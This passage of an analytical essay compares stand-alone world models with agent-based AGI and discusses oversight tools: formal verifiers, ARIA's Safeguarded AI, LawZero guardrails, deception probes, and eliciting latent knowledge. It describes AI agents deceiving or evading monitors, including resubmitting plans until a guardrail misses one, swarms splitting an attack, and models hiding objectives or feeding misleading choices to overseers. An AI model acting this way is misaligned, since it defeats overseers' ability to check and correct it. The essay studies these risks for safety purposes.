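The October figure comes from an interview in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The middle of Hassabis's range moved about five years closer between January and October, so the latest estimate should carry a wide margin of error. In April, he said that his view hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, which doesn't entirely fit his January statement that it might take until 2036. Tom's Guide adds that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly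 to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, doesn't expect AGI this decade. He agrees with the reasons Hassabis gave in January: AI systems were far from true invention, and robots were far from human skill.

LeCun gives no date for AGI but disagrees with Hassabis about how to get there. In July, LeCun said that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, arguing that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In January, Hassabis had rejected the idea that such models are a dead end. He said that large foundation models, the broadly trained networks behind systems like Gemini, would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only question was whether they would be all of it (Kantrowitz,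 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

These positions imply very different orders of arrival. In LeCun's best case, researchers will be convinced within five years, by about 2031, that they are on a good path. That is two or three years after Hassabis expects AGI. LeCun's world models could still come first if he is right that language models will stall. But if Hassabis is right about the date, a stand-alone universal model would come first only if somebody built it much faster than LeCun expects to. And if AGI needs both a foundation model and a world model, developers may well join the two, producing the merged outcome.

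In 2024, 267 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 95% chance of "yes" to Matthew Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* This forecast doesn't help predict whether a universal world model or AGI would come first, because LeCun's world models and Google's agents both use deep learning. A more useful question would be whether a model with no agent training will match the best specialists in an agreed list of fields before any AI system can do an agreed list of jobs.

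### What to expect on each view

The two views lead to different predictions:

| | Stand-alone view | Component view |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | People use a universal predictor for months or years, and AGI may follow soon after someone turns it into an agent | Prediction and action improve together, and AGI can arrive without a separate universal predictor |
| Investment | Companies pay for sensors, experiments and records of outcomes, and earn money by selling predictions | Companies pay for training agents, and earn money from the work those agents finish |
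| Warning signs of AGI | One model matches specialists in more and more fields while agents still fail at long jobs | Agents finish longer jobs in less familiar fields |

A universal predictor would be an early warning of AGI if the stand-alone view is right. But on the component view it wouldn't appear before AGI, so the lack of one shouldn't reassure anyone that AGI is far away. Anyone trying to anticipate AGI would be safer watching the agents too.

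Some observations would favour the stand-alone view:

- A model with no agent training matches the best specialists in fields that nobody had in mind when they trained it.
- A bare predictor with a good news feed beats forecasting agents that do their own searches.
- Agents that plan with a separate world model outperform agents that learned prediction and action together.
- Governments or companies routinely use one separate model to compare actions in many unrelated fields.

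Others would favour the component view:

- Data that agents collect for themselves improve predictions much more than the same amount of recorded data.
- Agents complete month-long jobs in unfamiliar fields while separate models still trail the specialists.
- Laboratories stop keeping usable versions of their models from before the agent training.
- The most accurate predictions in most fields come only as part of an agent's advice.

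These observations are not all independent evidence. For example, a good news feed could help the same bare predictor both beat the forecasting agents and win government customers, in which case the two results would partly reflect a single cause.

### An illustrative update

Suppose that you give the stand-alone view a 30% chance, a number chosen only for illustration. A company then releases a model with no agent training that matches the best specialists in five fields nobody had planned for. You judge that this was five times as likely to happen if the stand-alone view is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five:

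new odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 5 = 2.14

new probability = 2.14 / (1 + 2.14) = 68%

If the evidence had been five times as likely with the view wrong, the probability would have fallen to about 8%.

The hard part is choosing the factor of five, because "wrong" covers several outcomes. A company on its way to a merged system might also release a good predictor. Here is the same update with all four outcomes, again with invented numbers:

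| Outcome | Probability before | Chance of such a release | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Agents first | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| Merged | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| No universal model | 10% | 10% | 3% |

The release is still five times as likely under "model first" as under "agents first". But it is less than twice as likely under "model first" as under the other three outcomes taken together, so the probability of "model first" rises only to 44%. To tell "model first" apart from the merged outcome, you would have to see what happened when the company tried to turn its model into an agent. If the agent still failed at long jobs a year later, while the predictor kept matching specialists in new fields, that would favour "model first".

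## What each view means for oversight

If a separate world model arrives before AGI, overseers can use it to predict the results of an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the knowledge exists only inside agents, overseers have to extract it from the same systems they are checking.

### A world model as a checking instrument

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how such checks could work. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

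- The *world model* predicts what the AI's outputs would do to the world.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The AI can remain a black box, because its proposals take effect only if the verifier approves them. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

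Imagine an AI that controls part of a power grid and proposes to shut down a gas plant at noon because solar power is cheaper. Four gas plants are running, and they also hold the voltage down when it surges. With invented numbers, the three parts could be:

- World model: V = 400 + max(0, s − 6n), where V is the highest voltage in kilovolts (kV), n is the number of gas plants running, and s is the size of the surge, which can be anything from 0 to 30 kV.
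- Specification: the voltage must stay between 380 and 420 kV.
- Verifier: V never falls below 400 and is highest when s is 30, so checking that one value covers every possible surge.

| Gas plants left running | Highest voltage, by the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 412 kV | Approve |
| 2 | 418 kV | Approve |
| 1 | 424 kV | Reject |

The AI is therefore allowed to shut down one or two plants, but not three. Checking this requires a model of one grid rather than a universal model. Checking an agent that can do almost anything requires a much broader model. For example, whether a chatbot's advice harms somebody can depend on medicine, the law and that person's family.

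### When the model is wrong in the case that matters

The model leaves out the solar farms' safety switches, which disconnect a farm when the voltage passes 410 kV. Each disconnection raises the voltage by another 5 kV. With three gas plants running, a surge of 30 kV takes the grid to 412 kV. One solar farm disconnects, raising the voltage to 417 kV, and then a second disconnects, raising it to 422 kV. The proof was correct, but only for a grid without those switches. With all four gas plants running, the voltage would have peaked at 406 kV, too low to trigger the switches, so the omission did no harm until the AI relied on the model.

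Spain and Portugal had a blackout of this general kind on 28 April 2025. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade while the voltage rose. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish utilities paid for, notes that grid operators already use simulations to plan for voltage problems, but that these work only if the models are accurate and the operators rerun them in time.

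The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, uses the Iberian blackout to argue for mathematical proofs of safety, and one of his sample requirements is that the voltage never drop below a certain level. Proving only that requirement would not have covered the danger, because the voltage went too high. Grid engineers would certainly also set an upper limit, but in less familiar fields people may not know which limits to set.

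Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model errors weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step is five minutes and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 97% for a day (288 steps) but only 0.003% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in ten million. These guarantees are minimums, and the grid would usually do much better because most errors are harmless. But nobody can measure an error rate of one in ten million for events that have never happened.

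Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want software that watches for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a trusted backup. Spain had little time for that. ENTSO-E (2026) lists a loss of 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid at 12:33:19, 22 seconds later. Automatic systems then cut off some customers to save the grid, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage. EPRI adds that cutting demand can make high voltage worse, so a backup has to suit the failure that happens.

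An accurate predictor can still be a poor basis for safety. Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that unsafe decisions can also start with faulty observations, bad planning or a later update. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, just above having no world model. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and Level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

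This limits how useful the stand-alone view is for oversight, even if the view is true. Systems like Genie 4 and V-JEPA 2 are at Level 1, and a universal model of the same kind would be too, even if it passed every test of separateness. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest giving the verifier a range of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. That could work for household electricity demand, but a chatbot's verifier would block nearly every reply, because almost any advice is dangerous if the listener might do anything with it.

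### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into trying to make this approach practical. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts write human-auditable mathematical models, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as power grid balancing. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

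ARIA has since dropped a large part of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 it had moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

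ARIA's programme now focuses on cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027. As of early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would then attack. It hadn't yet named the winners of an earlier call for similar work. The programme has also prompted some research on power grids, including PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project to give safety guarantees to AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity use.

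Starting with software makes sense because software is one of the easiest things to model. A program's behaviour follows from its code, so most of the uncertainty is about its inputs, hardware and attackers. However, verifying a firewall would be little evidence that a gatekeeper could handle a power grid, let alone an economy. The £18 million decision also fits the component view fairly well, since ARIA now expects general models to supply the modelling skill it had planned to develop separately.

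### Reviewing other companies' agents

Bengio wants to use a goal-free predictor sooner and more broadly, as a guardrail on agents that other companies have already built. He told Wiblin that a prediction of harm is enough to stop a bad action, so the system doing the checking doesn't need goals.

The predictor needs a lot of information. Suppose an agent wants to copy a company's customer database to a new server. Given only that, the predictor might estimate a 0.1% chance of data theft, since most such copies are routine backups. If it were also given the fact that the agent had set up the server ten minutes earlier with a password found in someone's email, the estimate might rise to 60%. LawZero intends its system to analyse an agent's history as well as its actions and responses. The predictor would also need the agent's instructions and permissions, and details of how the company's computers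 are set up.

A guardrail may need to know about other agents too. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. If one agent finds a weakness, another collects passwords and a third logs in, a guardrail that reviews each agent separately may not flag any of them. To detect such a plan, companies would have to share records they normally keep private, or at least run the same guardrail on their own servers and let it compare summaries.

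An untrusted agent could also look for the guardrail's mistakes. LawZero's safety theorem excludes questions that attackers have designed to fool the predictor, but an agent that keeps revising a blocked plan may produce such questions. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans, and its misses are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 99.996% chance of getting at least one through. If the guardrail suspends the agent after three refusals, that chance falls to about 3%. In this example, limiting attempts reduces the risk more than a modest improvement in the predictor would.

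TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio's view that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, the proposal depends on something close to the stand-alone view. On the component view, the best agents would know more than any separate predictor and could find dangerous plans that the predictor wouldn't recognize. LawZero's prospects improved when Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million (US$216 million) in September 2026, but that is well short of the cost of a full-scale system.

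Bengio's requirement is probably too strict for many everyday risks. A guardrail doesn't have to match the best agent to predict that deleting a hospital's records would be harmful. But a weaker guardrail would miss plans whose danger only an expert could recognize, and those plans matter most as agents improve.

### Getting the knowledge out of an agent

If the component view is right, the best source of information about an agent's plan is often the agent itself. Overseers could infer its world model from its choices with the recovery method of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't require access to the agent's weights. But the method assumes that the agent pursues each goal it receives. An agent that wanted to mislead its overseers could deliberately make wrong choices, which would lead them to recover a false model.

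Overseers with access to the weights can read the agent's activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network in 2026. In "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, used a probe on a much larger network, the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3. They trained the probe to distinguish the model's honest answers from its deceptive ones, then tested it on cases such as concealing insider trading. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers at a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations.

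The probe's false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, ten million answers would include 1,000 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 950 of them but also flag about 100,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probe promising but not yet a reliable defence.

Overseers can also ask an agent to write down what it knows as a program. People can read and test such programs, including those GPT-6 Astra wrote in *Unsatz*, but a deceptive agent could leave out important knowledge.

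| Method | What overseers need | Scale so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from choices | Many answers from the agent | 20 states (2025) | Far too slow, and the agent can choose misleadingly |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Deception in a 70-billion-parameter model (2025), 4,580 intersections (2026) | No labels for facts that people don't know |
| Written programs | A cooperative agent | 48 of 80 small worlds (2026) | The agent can leave things out |

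*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes building agents that learn world models engineers can check formally from the start. This would give overseers much of what they want from a separate model, even if the component view is right. The proposal builds on results for parts of the problem, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a general agent.

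### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes the hardest version of the extraction problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of locks and traps. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

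Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video looks perfect. The predictor may well represent the theft in its activations, because it had to work out what the thief would do in order to predict the video. The overseers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well:

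| Situation | True answer | Reporter that translates what the predictor knows | Reporter that says what a person watching would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, photograph in front of camera | No | No | Yes |

Overseers can label the first two situations, and both reporters get those right. The reporters give different answers in the third, but overseers would mislabel that one. They could stage a theft with a photograph and label it correctly, but a reporter could then learn to say what a person who knows about photographs would believe. That reporter would still be wrong when a different trick fooled such a person.

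The problem also affects the stand-alone view. The predictor in the vault example has no goals, and developers could train it separately from the planner. If a universal model predicted only what cameras and other instruments would show, its owners would still have to find out whether the diamond was actually in the vault. Scientist AI would answer that question directly, but only if the statement "the diamond is in the vault" kept its ordinary meaning during training.

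Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that would work in the worst case, and nobody has found one. Researchers have had more success with easier cases. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the activations recovered 89% of the lost accuracy, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is evidence that a network can hold a correct answer it doesn't give, and that people can find it. But people already knew the answers to those questions, so the result doesn't show whether probes would expose a trick that no person would notice.

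### What the law covers

Current laws on advanced AI define their scope by how general a model is and how much computing went into its training. They don't require it to have goals or to act, so a stand-alone universal model could fall under all three of the main ones:

| Law | Main definition | Would it cover a stand-alone universal model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output", adaptable to many tasks, and trained with over 10^26 operations | Yes, if large enough |
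| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's, after amendments in 2026 | Yes, if large enough |
| EU AI Act | A model with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks | Probably, with extra duties normally starting above 10^25 operations |

Scientist AI is a harder case because its probabilities could be about anything but it outputs only numbers, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't "designed for generality of output". European Commission guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A predictor that returned only numbers would not meet the output criterion, but the guidelines allow exceptions for models that are clearly general. Genie 4 meets the output criterion, while the guidelines exclude models built only to simulate the weather.

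A law can apply to a model without addressing what makes it dangerous. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by three kinds of event: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's or user's control. A model that only makes predictions fits only the weapons category, so a bank run caused by one of its forecasts wouldn't count.

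The heaviest duties in California and New York also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AMI Labs and LawZero could each train a very large model and still avoid them. Europe's rules apply to models on the market. The Act's preamble generally exempts a model that a company uses only internally, as long as that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An investment fund that used a private universal model to trade might qualify for this exemption.

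For the component view, the important legal question is whether overseers can look inside an agent. The EU Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. SB 53 relies instead on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

Access to a model affects what auditors can find. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed.

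### Who could misuse a very good predictor

Anyone could use a predictor without goals to pursue their own. A poisoner could ask which compound doctors are least likely to detect, and a hacker could ask which of 100 attacks a bank would miss. A government could ask which citizens are likely to protest and what message would keep them at home. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety guarantee. Bengio told Wiblin that he now considers a dictatorship built with AI probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control.

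Sole access to a universal world model would be especially valuable. Suppose a contract pays £1 if a certain law passes, and the market price is 50p. The model correctly gives the law a 60% chance. If only one fund has the model, it makes an average profit of 10p per contract, a 20% return. If every trader has it, the price rises to about 60p and the profit disappears. Likewise, in a negotiation or a war, a forecast is worth most to a side whose opponent lacks it.

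The owner of such a model would therefore have a strong reason to keep it secret. The public might then not hear about it, which makes a universal model less useful as an early warning of AGI. On the component view, the equivalent power would belong to whoever controlled the best agents, which could carry out plans as well as predict their results.

Giving everyone access would reduce the advantage of a single owner but would also help the poisoner. A sensible compromise is to open forecasts of floods and epidemics to everyone but tightly restrict questions about pathogens. That leaves the problem of who sets the restrictions. Bengio proposes a treaty in which countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that machine-checkable proofs would help rivals trust such agreements.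 A proof could show that a system meets a specification, but it could not rule out that the owner has a second, hidden system.

### Measures worth having on either view

Several measures would be useful whichever view is right:

- *Keep a copy from before the agent training.* On the stand-alone view, this copy could be an early version of the universal model. On the component view, it may be the best second opinion available on what an agent proposes.
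- *Give independent auditors access to weights and training data.* A separate predictor can have hidden faults just as an agent can.
- *Record what agents predicted, what they did and what happened.* Overseers could use these records to measure how often a guardrail is wrong, and developers could use them to train a better one.
- *Use narrow, audited models for critical systems now.* A grid operator can benefit from a verified controller, a monitor and a backup without waiting for a universal model.
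- *Extend reporting duties to powerful models in private use, whatever the developer's revenue.* This would cover both a secret predictor and a secret agent.
- *Add protection at the point where harm would occur.* Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine would refuse a dangerous sequence whether a predictor, an agent or a person had designed it.
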